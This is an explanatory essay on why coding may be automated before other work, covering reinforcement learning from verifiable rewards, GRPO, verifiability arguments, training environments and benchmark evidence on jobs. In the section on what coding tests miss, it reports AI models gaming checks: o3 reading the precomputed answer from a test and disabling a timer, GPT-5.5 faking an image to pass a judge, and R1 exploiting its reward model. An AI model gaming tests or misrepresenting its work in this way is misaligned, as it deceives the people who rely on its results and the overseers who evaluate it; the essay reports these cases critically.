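# Why coding might be automated first: verifiable rewards and digital environments

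## How does a model learn from code that can be checked?

Many AI researchers expect AI to automate coding before most other skilled work, mainly because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. During training, an AI model can therefore attempt coding problems millions of times, receive an automatic score for each attempt, and improve from the scores.

Coding, meaning writing and changing programs, is only part of software engineering, which also includes deciding what to build, designing it, reviewing changes, releasing the result and maintaining it. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Andrej Karpathy (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI, describes using a coding agent, a model that works through a task using software tools, to build an app that illustrates restaurant menus. The agent matched each payment to a user account by email address. The code was plausible, but the design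 was wrong because a customer can pay with one address and log in with another. A test written on the assumption that the addresses match would have passed. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists correctness, efficiency, security and readability among the goals that developers have to combine into a single score, but tests mostly measure correctness. The fact that code can be checked is therefore mainly a reason to expect the automation of coding, rather than of software engineering as a whole.

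### Pretraining, then practice

Developers first pretrain a large language model on a huge body of text. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The AI company Reflection used 23.8 trillion tokens to pretrain its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Much of the text is code, so a pretrained model can already write programs that resemble published ones, including their mistakes.

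Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program computes the score, the score is called a verifiable reward, and the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In his review of 2025, Karpathy described RLVR as the major new stage that developers added to training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025).

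The two stages depend on each other. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its first reasoning model, says the model can produce plausible solutions because it was pretrained on mathematics and code. RL then selects the good solutions and makes them more likely, which works only if the model sometimes produces a good one.

### One bug fix, step by step

RL takes place in an environment, which consists of a task, the tools and files to work on it, and a checker. For a bug fix, *SWE-World* (2026) defines the components as a repository (a project's code and its history), the version that contains the bug, a description of the problem, and a set of unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour). The reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

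In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of training at Salesforce on real bug reports from GitHub, the code-hosting site. For each report, the system starts a container, a sealed copy of the project at the faulty version with everything needed to run it. The model gets only a command line. It searches and reads files, edits the code, perhaps runs the project's tests, and eventually stops. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The checker then runs hidden tests inside the container and returns a 1 or a 0.

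The model attempts each bug eight times, each time in a separate container so that the attempts don't overwrite each other's edits and spoil the scores. The training software compares the eight scores, changes the model's weights slightly, and moves on to other bugs. Over 60 rounds, the success rate rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43. The average attempt also grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens, as the model began to investigate more before editing.

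Those scores are from the training tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well Beam would do on unfamiliar projects. During the run, Reflection also tested Beam on coding problems kept out of RL. On one such benchmark, DeepSWE, Beam solved 35% of the problems on a single try when the run was 79% complete, and 41% at the end.

### How eight scores become a change in the weights

A bare score of 1 or 0 carries little information until there is something to compare it with. Older methods trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the other attempts at the same task as the comparison. DeepSeek went on to train R1 with it. Each rollout receives an "advantage":

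advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts fix the bug. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

The update makes the tokens of the passing rollouts more probable and those of the failing rollouts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model keep training stable. The rarer a pass is within the group, the larger its advantage. If only 1 of the 8 rollouts had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, whereas with 7 passes each would have received +0.38.

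The signal is crude because every step of a passing rollout gets the same credit, including any pointless detour. Useful steps are reinforced more than useless ones only because they appear more often in passing rollouts than in failing ones, and detecting that difference takes many rollouts. To train R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned by RL alone, DeepSeek made 10,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Reflection generated over 100 million rollouts for Beam in four weeks.

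When all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025) proposes discarding tasks with uniform results and continuing to sample until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results. With this change, training reached the same performance sooner.

Tasks therefore have to suit the model's current level. If a model fixes a certain bug a quarter of the time, a group of eight independent attempts has about a 90% chance of mixed results. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, that chance falls to about 8%. Reflection kept nearly one million of several million candidate tasks across all its subjects, judging difficulty by Beam's own performance. But mixed results don't guarantee progress. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 problems on which models improved slowly. Every problem produced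 some usable signal over five training runs, and 35 produced at least as much as the average learnable problem.

### Verifiability as a forecast

*Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) bases a prediction about jobs on this training method. Karpathy argues that a person forecasting the effect of computers around 1980 should have looked at how specifiable each task was, meaning how easily someone could write down its rules. Typing, bookkeeping and the work of human calculators were highly specifiable, so programmers could write software for them by hand. With neural networks, people state an objective and training searches for a program that meets it. Karpathy therefore argues that the best predictor is now verifiability, the extent to which a model can practise the task.

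Practice, on this account, needs an environment with three properties:

- resettable: the model can start a fresh attempt;
- efficient: it can make a great many attempts;
- rewardable: an automatic process can score each one.

The bug fix has all three properties. Starting a new container undoes whatever the last attempt changed, hundreds of containers can run side by side, and the tests provide the score. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel uses the word "grindability" for roughly the resettable and efficient parts. Where a task lacks these properties, a model has to improve by imitating people or through skills that happen to carry over from other training. Karpathy uses this to explain why AI ability is "jagged", far ahead in mathematics and code and behind in work that calls for strategy or common sense.

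One of his examples of a verifiable quantity is the time people spend watching videos. A machine can measure it, so a model can learn to increase it, whether or not the viewers are better off. A quantity is verifiable in this sense if a machine can measure it, even if there is no right answer.

The AI researcher Jason Wei had made a similar argument in July 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts from the observation that some tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. "Verifier's law" says that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Wei breaks verifiability into five properties, which the table applies to a bug fix and to two of Wei's examples of work that is slow to check, an essay and a new diet.

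| Property | Bug fix with good tests | Essay | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, for the behaviour under test | No | Partly: people can agree on a blood pressure reading and still disagree on what it is worth |
| Fast to verify: seconds per solution | Often, though large projects take longer | No: checking the facts can take longer than writing | No: years |
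| Scalable to verify: many solutions at once | Yes | Only with another model as the grader | Poorly: every diet needs its own volunteers |
| Low noise: the check tracks real quality | Mostly | No: graders differ | No: bodies differ, and people stray from diets |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | No: pass or fail | Partly: readers have preferences | Yes: weight and blood pressure are matters of degree |

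The marks are judgement calls, but the broad pattern is hard to dispute. The diet scores better than the bug fix on the last row, which is a little surprising. Wei answers that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples turns them into a graded measure, and GRPO's group mean does something similar for a single task.

When training R1, DeepSeek scored answers to mathematics and coding problems by fixed rules. General requests have no such rules, so DeepSeek trained a separate reward model on preference judgements and used its scores as the reward. It used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because with more steps R1 began to exploit the reward model.

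### Making a task easier to check

A task's place in such a table can change because, as Wei points out, work done beforehand can make checking much easier. Marking a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but once someone has written thorough tests, those tests can check each proposed solution in seconds.

AI companies now do this preparation at a large scale. Reflection's pipeline starts from a change that programmers made to a real project. An agent goes back to the version before the change, works out how to install and run it, and writes a checker. Reflection keeps the task only if the checker fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and the tests that passed before still pass. Other models then look for tests that enforce something the task description never mentions, and for tests so weak that an incomplete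 fix would pass. Reflection also makes tasks by having an agent delete a working feature and its tests from a project, so that the task is to rebuild the feature. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model, describes a similar process for turning problem reports and their fixes into environments.

Machines do much of the preparation, but the mined tasks start from fixes and tests that human engineers had already produced at work, and essay writing doesn't produce a comparable set of checks.

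Preparation also helps outside training. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, had a coding agent speed up Liquid, a piece of the company's open-source software. The project had 974 unit tests to catch breakage, and Lütke added a script that reported speed, which turned the vague request "make it faster" into a measurable goal. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmarks.

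### Is it a law?

Wei's word "proportional" makes the claim a strong one, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. A test would need a scale of verifiability, a measure of how much training each task needs for a given improvement, and data on a wide range of tasks. The closest work is *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), in which Bouke Klein Teeselink and Philip Moreira Tomei rate work tasks by how feasible RL training on them would be, and combine the ratings into scores for occupations. The ratings provide something like the scale, but they don't show whether models improve in line with it.

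Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so the evidence can't establish that AI solved the others because they were easy to verify.

In the Salesforce experiment, Luo and colleagues also used the same model and settings on two other kinds of work. In web research, where another model judged the answers against a reference, success rose from about 0.22 to 0.52. In everyday tasks such as placing orders, where the checker inspected the application's own records, it rose only from about 0.48 to 0.55, even though that check seems cleaner. The tasks and starting points also differed, which makes a fair comparison difficult, so these results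 don't refute Wei. They do show that RLVR works well beyond code once someone has built a checker.

Better support comes from comparing two kinds of programming task. R1 outperformed about 96% of human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, where solutions are short and tests run quickly. On software engineering benchmarks, it barely improved on DeepSeek's previous model. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the long time each evaluation took, which had kept the company from applying RL to such tasks at scale. Both kinds of task had tests, so the difference fits Wei's second property, but later work has shown that engineering can reduce the obstacle. Beam's typical rollout took 12 minutes, but about one update in five included a rollout of more than six hours, so Reflection kept updating the weights while slow rollouts were still running.

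The law's other half can't be disproved unless someone says in advance which tasks are possible. If a model fails at an easily checked task, a defender can always reply that the task wasn't "possible to solve". Alperen Keles, who also writes about verifiability, offers factorisation as a test case. Anyone can check a proposed set of prime factors by multiplying them, yet nobody expects a model to learn to factorise huge numbers by practising. Keles attributes this to not being able to tell how wrong a wrong answer is, and he proposes that what matters is verifiable progress.

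GRPO trains a model by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same task, so it gets no signal when every attempt fails. Eight guesses at the factors of a 600-digit number would all score zero, and so would the next eight. A bug fix is also scored pass or fail, but a pretrained model can already fix some bugs, and training on those successes can help it fix harder ones. This suggests a much narrower, testable version of Wei's law, which is that RLVR improves a model on tasks that a machine can check and that the model, or a model trained on easier versions, already solves occasionally. Developers can measure how often a model solves a task by sampling its answers before training.

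In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy gave two reasons for the rapid progress in coding: unit tests provide a verifiable reward, and coding is worth so much to business customers that the largest share of the AI companies' staff works on it. In his talk at the Sequoia event that month, he added that many verifiable environments probably never made it into training because the skills involved weren't valuable enough. Coding has had both verifiable rewards and high commercial value, so its lead alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

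## What else makes software easier to automate than other computer work?

Plenty of office work is as easy to check as a bug fix. A program can check whether an expense claim was entered with the right amount, or compare the totals in a spreadsheet with the correct ones. Checkability alone therefore doesn't explain why AI advanced faster in coding than in other office work. Patel pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, that programmers had felt most of the effect of AI, and that coding dominated what businesses paid AI companies for direct access to their models. He would have expected a general-purpose model to take over one small task from consultants, another from accountants, and so on across office work.

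### Text, data and tools

Karpathy replied that coding suits language models unusually well. Programmers have always worked in text, and language models learn from text. The models can also learn from a great deal of public code, which gives RL some early successes to build on. Karpathy had seen RL struggle without such successes on Universe, an early OpenAI project in which he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent wasn't built on a language model, so it mostly stumbled around and earned too few rewards to learn from.

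Programmers had also built tools for themselves, such as code editors and diffs, that happen to suit agents. A diff shows exactly which lines a change adds and removes, so a person can review an agent's work without rereading the whole program. Karpathy contrasted this with slides, which are spatial arrangements of graphics. He knew of no tool that shows what an agent has changed in a slide, so someone would have to build one.

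These tools work better for coding than for the rest of software engineering. When Karpathy made his menu app, writing the code was easy compared with putting the app online, which meant connecting hosting, logins, payments and a domain name using services designed for people to click through.

Patel doubted that working in text fully explained why software is easier to automate. He had tried to get models to tidy up interview transcripts and pick out clips worth posting, which are also text-in, text-out tasks. In a June essay, Patel (2025) rated the models five out of ten at such work. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get a model to write good flashcards by showing it examples, training it further and letting it look up reference material, but he was never satisfied with the results.

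Karpathy said that being text-based makes a task easier to automate, but not trivial. He suggested that code is more structured than prose, but said he didn't have a very good answer.

These are a few people's experiences with the models of 2025, and Patel acknowledged that further training might have helped him. Still, flashcards plausibly differ from code because no program can run a flashcard and report that it is bad. The evidence comes weeks later, when the reader does or doesn't remember the material. Code has the advantages of being text and being quick to check. Flashcards have only the first, and expense claims have only the second because they involve working through forms on a screen.

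### Practising on identical copies

"Computer use" is AI companies' term for operating software as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. In June 2026, Patel asked in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why models had improved at it so slowly, given how easy it is to check whether an order went through or a tax return was submitted.

A year earlier, Patel had offered some reasons why other computer work is harder to automate than software. Models had seen far less computer use than text in pretraining. An attempt might run for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had worked. The model also had to process images and video, which take more computing than text. He estimated that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

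The 2026 essay added another reason, grindability, which Patel thinks people underrate. A thousand agents can work on the same missing feature at once, each in its own copy of the repository. They can't all practise on Amazon's live checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Amazon has already blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the AI training business for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026.

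A container running ten-minute attempts around the clock completes 144 a day, so 1,000 containers would produce 144,000 scored attempts a day. In the time a two-year lawsuit takes to produce one result, they would produce about 105 million.

The lawsuit also can't be rerun from the same starting point with a different opening argument, so GRPO would have nothing to compare, and nobody could tell from a win which of the lawyer's decisions mattered. Even if a firm fought 1,000 cases at once, each result would come from a different dispute. Patel makes the same point about building a business and winning an election, where the result may take months or years of real events that no data centre can replay.

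All this matters because models learn so little from each attempt. A person can become a good litigator on one career's worth of cases.

### Has computer use caught up?

Patel also expected computer use to improve a great deal once models could code well enough to build faithful copies of popular applications.

Models already do well on short desktop tasks. Those in the original OSWorld benchmark typically take a person about two minutes. For a checked version of that benchmark, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best specialised agent at 90.2%.

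*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, is much harder. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit a reimbursement claim through an old-fashioned web portal. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a new email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The table gives the share of tasks that models completed in full, and a partial score for the checkpoints they reached.

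| Model | Who ran the test | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its maker | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, its maker, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The first result dates from June 2026. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published scores, listed the others by late November. Settings varied between runs, and Anthropic's changes make the last row a poor comparison with the rest. The list also lacks the latest models, so the current best may be higher.

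Computer use is nearly solved on short tasks and improving quickly on long ones, but it isn't yet dependable. It still trails coding, though it's hard to say by how much because the two fields use different tests with no common scale.

Speed has become less of an obstacle. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model needed about 40 minutes per task on a subset of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for its predecessor. At that pace, 1,000 copies of the test environment would allow 36,000 attempts a day. That is a quarter of the figure for ten-minute bug fixes, but still a large amount of practice.

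XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well, but over a long task they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. These remaining errors have little to do with screens and would also spoil a long software project.

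In 2025, the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken told Patel that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. Patel took this to mean an agent that could do a person's taxes on request, including handling the receipts, and he bet against it. He gave even odds that AI would manage a small business's taxes by 2028. His caution looks justified so far, since the best listed models fully complete fewer than half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

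XLANG Lab and its collaborators built OSWorld 2.0 around 31 self-hosted websites, including stand-ins for email, banking and team chat. The rising scores therefore measure what agents can do on copies, and don't measure how well they would do on live sites whose owners want to keep them out.

### What AI companies choose to train

In his talk at the Sequoia event in April 2026, Karpathy said that models' uneven abilities depend on both what is verifiable and what "labs care" about. For example, he thinks much of the sharp improvement at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the pretraining text, though some people attribute it to a general rise in intelligence. Labs give code this kind of attention because it brings in money.

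In the written summary of the talk, a spike in capability roughly equals verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. An AI model wrote that summary, as Karpathy noted when he posted it. The ideas appear separately in the transcript, which a model also cleaned up, but they aren't multiplied there. The formula also fits chess badly, because models got much better at chess even though it has little economic value. Commercial value probably matters mainly because it attracts training effort.

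Mathematics is a similar case. It is text, a machine can check many of the answers, and a model can practise it endlessly, but the market for it is far smaller than the market for software. Even so, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems. Companies trained models on mathematics early partly because the tasks are easy to make, since a problem with a known answer often needs no software environment.

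Training choices also make models better at some parts of coding than others. Karpathy complains that models often write code that works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. He repeatedly asked a model to simplify microGPT, his deliberately tiny program for training a language model, and it couldn't. He suspects training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one, and he sees no fundamental reason why companies couldn't add one.

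### Buying the same advantages for other work

If software leads partly because companies have put more effort into it, they can also put effort into other computer work. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis count more than 35 young companies that sell environments to AI developers. Some of these companies hire programmers to copy the websites of businesses such as DoorDash. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned prices of around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging app Slack.

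Tasks are a separate expense, usually $200 to $2,000 each. Coding has an advantage because much of the raw material is free. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. Buying that many tasks at the usual prices would cost about $4 million to $43 million.

That gives software a head start, but not a lasting one, because companies of this size can afford to build environments for other work. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing, more than most tasks cost to make. They found that business workflows, such as filing reports or updating customer records, had become a major area of growth.

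Good training environments are harder to buy. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to use for training. Their interviewees most consistently worried about reward hacking, which means scoring well on the checker without doing the intended task. XLANG Lab and its collaborators give the example of a task that calls for the shortest walking route. If the checker tests only the stops, a driving route earns full credit.

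Much professional work has no single correct result to check for. Environment companies therefore hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to design tasks and write rubrics, which list the criteria for grading the work. Karpathy believes that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent, and suggests that a panel of AI judges could give reasonable scores even for writing. But when a model does the grading, the model in training may learn to get high scores rather than to do the work well, as R1 did with its reward model. OSWorld 2.0 uses AI judges for only about 12% of the total score, and gives them yes-or-no checklists rather than asking for an overall grade.

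The first occupations to benefit are likely to be those whose work already happens inside software and in short, repeated pieces. Karpathy's example is the call centre, where an employee talks to a customer for perhaps ten minutes and changes some entries in a database. Even there, he expected AI to handle about 80% of the volume at first and pass the rest to people. A company can copy the database and simulate the customer, but a jury or a market's response to a new product is much harder to simulate convincingly.

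### Does the training carry over?

The remaining hope for automating work that nobody can copy or score is transfer, where practice on checkable tasks also makes a model better at other things. Patel describes this as the AI companies' main research bet. They expect that training on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving ability, including the ability to keep going for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. He calls whether this will work an open empirical question.

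There is some evidence that skills transfer to untrained tasks. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) notes that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to do so. But a photograph's location has a right answer, and skills transfer more easily to a task like that than to one nobody can check. The earlier model o1 improved most in verifiable domains.

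Other hints are weaker. One founder told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. Dwarkesh Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short stretches of text may get worse when it handles long ones. Patel reasons that if skill doesn't carry over even from short tasks to long ones, it may not carry over from office tasks to building a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

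AI companies don't seem to rely on transfer alone. OpenAI partly credits Astra's progress in office work to "targeted training for professional environments". Direct training may be quicker than waiting for coding skills to transfer, so this doesn't show that transfer is weak. But it makes transfer hard to measure from outside the company, because a model that improves at spreadsheets may have been trained on them. A cleaner experiment would train a model on code alone and then have experts judge its work in an unrelated field.

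Researchers have also tried training models without an outside checker. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes training without known correct answers and identifies feedback design as the central difficulty. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that rewards from the model itself mostly reinforce answers it was already likely to give. Performance rises at first, then falls once the model's confidence no longer predicts whether its answers are correct. In a field without reliable checks, developers might not notice when the decline begins.

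## Is coding ahead of other jobs, and how much of the job is automated?

If checkable work is easier to automate, models should be better at coding than at most other office work, people should use them more for coding, and programmers' jobs should be affected sooner. The evidence on capability is fairly good, but the evidence on jobs is much weaker. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) said that the question of how to adapt to AI had reached software engineers and AI researchers first, ahead of lawyers and journalists. He also warned that the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents are about to take everyone's job.

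### What models can do

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average (*GDPval*, 2025). An expert in the field compares a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, according to Epoch AI. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that in 2025 models matched or beat the professionals on much of the work of software developers, but also on that of editors and government grants managers.

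Computing doesn't come out ahead in a much broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 41 language models, the newest from late 2025, on written versions of more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations. People with experience of the work rated the answers. The table shows how often they found an answer usable without edits, and how long the tasks take a person on average.

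| Job family | Usable without edits | Average human time |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

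Repair work can come top because the study includes only tasks that a written answer can help with. Computing falls below the overall average of 60%, partly because its tasks are long. Across the whole study, tasks that take ten times as long average about 6.6 percentage points lower. Computing tasks take about six times as long as office tasks, so length might account for roughly 5 points of the 8-point gap between them.

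The format also removed coding's main advantage, the chance to run a program, see it fail and fix it, because models had to answer in no more than 700 words and couldn't work with files. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. Even so, this is some evidence against the view that AI progress is mainly progress in code.

The research organisation METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time take humans. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, competition mathematics and science questions. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing about as fast. METR calls the individual estimates noisy, and they are now old. Its newer measurements mostly cover software tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion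 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few tasks that long.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, tests agents with a full set of tools on tasks drawn from professionals' past projects in 55 fields of digital work. The best combination of model and software fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50–55% in business and law, and below 25% in education.

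Every task in that benchmark has a checkable result, so checkability alone can't explain such a wide spread. Sun and colleagues think this is partly because developers train models far more on work close to code. Coding skill also helps with other jobs. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for graphical software, but agents often wrote scripts instead of using it. Scripts can work, but when the researchers sorted one agent's failures, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach.

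Progress outside coding has been quick too. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as animation, architecture and product design, and people judge whether a client would accept the work. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models earned 65% of the marks on average.

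Coding therefore looks level with other leading fields and well ahead of some work. Any ranking is provisional because researchers have tested AI on some jobs far more than others. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks by occupation. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks, although 88% of its work is digital, and law accounted for 0.3%.

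### Mathematics as a test of the theory

Mathematics has a better checker than code. Unit tests cover a limited number of cases, while a proof checker such as Lean checks every step of an argument. If the proof passes, the theorem is true as stated. If AI improves fastest where work can be checked most reliably, it should be at least as strong in mathematics as in coding.

Results from 2026 fit that prediction. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and had put the proof into Lean a day later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs came with Lean versions.

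These are harder intellectual problems than almost anything a working programmer faces, so coding isn't the only field where AI is far along. But solving one famous problem is different from doing a job reliably. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, though credit for the solution is disputed. With a dependable checker, thousands of failed attempts use up only computing time, because the checker rejects them. A company that asks an agent to change its billing system has no such checker, and a wrong change may reach customers.

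### What coding tests miss

Reward hacking is possible because a model can pass a test without doing the task. METR documented a case in June 2025, when it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster program for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the running test for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. The result looked correct and very fast, although o3 hadn't written the program it was asked for.

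Flawed tests can also make a model look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests, was long the standard measure of coding agents. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. With errors in both directions, a difference of a few points between two models may mean nothing.

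In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched a more demanding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0. It grades a change on whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for the code, would merge it. A maintainer might reject a change that passes every test because it duplicates existing code or will be hard to maintain, the faults Karpathy complains about. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. That is impressive on such a hard benchmark, but it still leaves a lot of work for reviewers.

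Checking work is harder still in fields without tests. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and the 3D model it delivered was crude. To spot the fake, an evaluator had to open the 3D file in the right software, which AI judges can't yet do reliably.

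### What remains of the engineer's job

Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed quickly. In October 2025 he said they had been no help with nanochat, his compact program for training a chatbot. He found them good at routine code that is common online, but nanochat was unusual, and they kept mistaking it for the more typical code in their training data. By February 2026, in a post that Willison quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited better quality, coherence and persistence over long tasks, but added that there were "a number of asterisks".

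By March, Karpathy had a coding agent running hundreds of experiments to improve the training of nanochat, the same project that agents had failed at in October. But the agent was now looking for changes that improved a measured result, whereas in October Karpathy had wanted help building the program.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described what is left in a podcast interview in November. As quoted in Willison (2026), *Lenny's Podcast*, engineers still have to:

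- understand what it is possible to build;
- decide what is a good idea to build;
- weigh the trade-offs, and decide which characteristics matter;
- make sure the software is fast and secure.

In *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (Rachitsky, 2026), Willison said that only typing out the code is "fading away" and that engineering knowledge makes it possible to direct agents so quickly. This is the view of one expert, who has been a professional engineer for 27 years and says the job changed more in the past year than in all the others combined.

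Some items on the list look easier to automate than others. Speed is easy to measure, and an agent has already made Shopify's Liquid software much faster. Security is partly testable, since an agent can search for known kinds of weakness. Deciding what is worth building is much harder to score, because the answer depends on what customers do months later.

Current benchmarks barely test that part of the job, because someone has already chosen and described each task. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, consider the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. METR says the same of its time horizons. An eight-hour task in its tests is one that would take a newcomer eight hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less. METR also found that agents did substantially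 worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic scoring.

Software engineering could therefore be among the first occupations that AI changes heavily but far from the first it automates completely. A call-centre worker who only answers routine questions, for example, has fewer duties left once a model can answer them than a software engineer has once a model can write code.

### How much people use AI for coding

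Coding's share of AI use depends heavily on the product. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that coding made up 36% of the use of its Claude chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, found that same month that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming. ChatGPT has a much broader audience, while Claude was already popular with programmers. Both figures predate the improvement in coding agents that Karpathy noticed, and neither includes all the coding people do through other tools.

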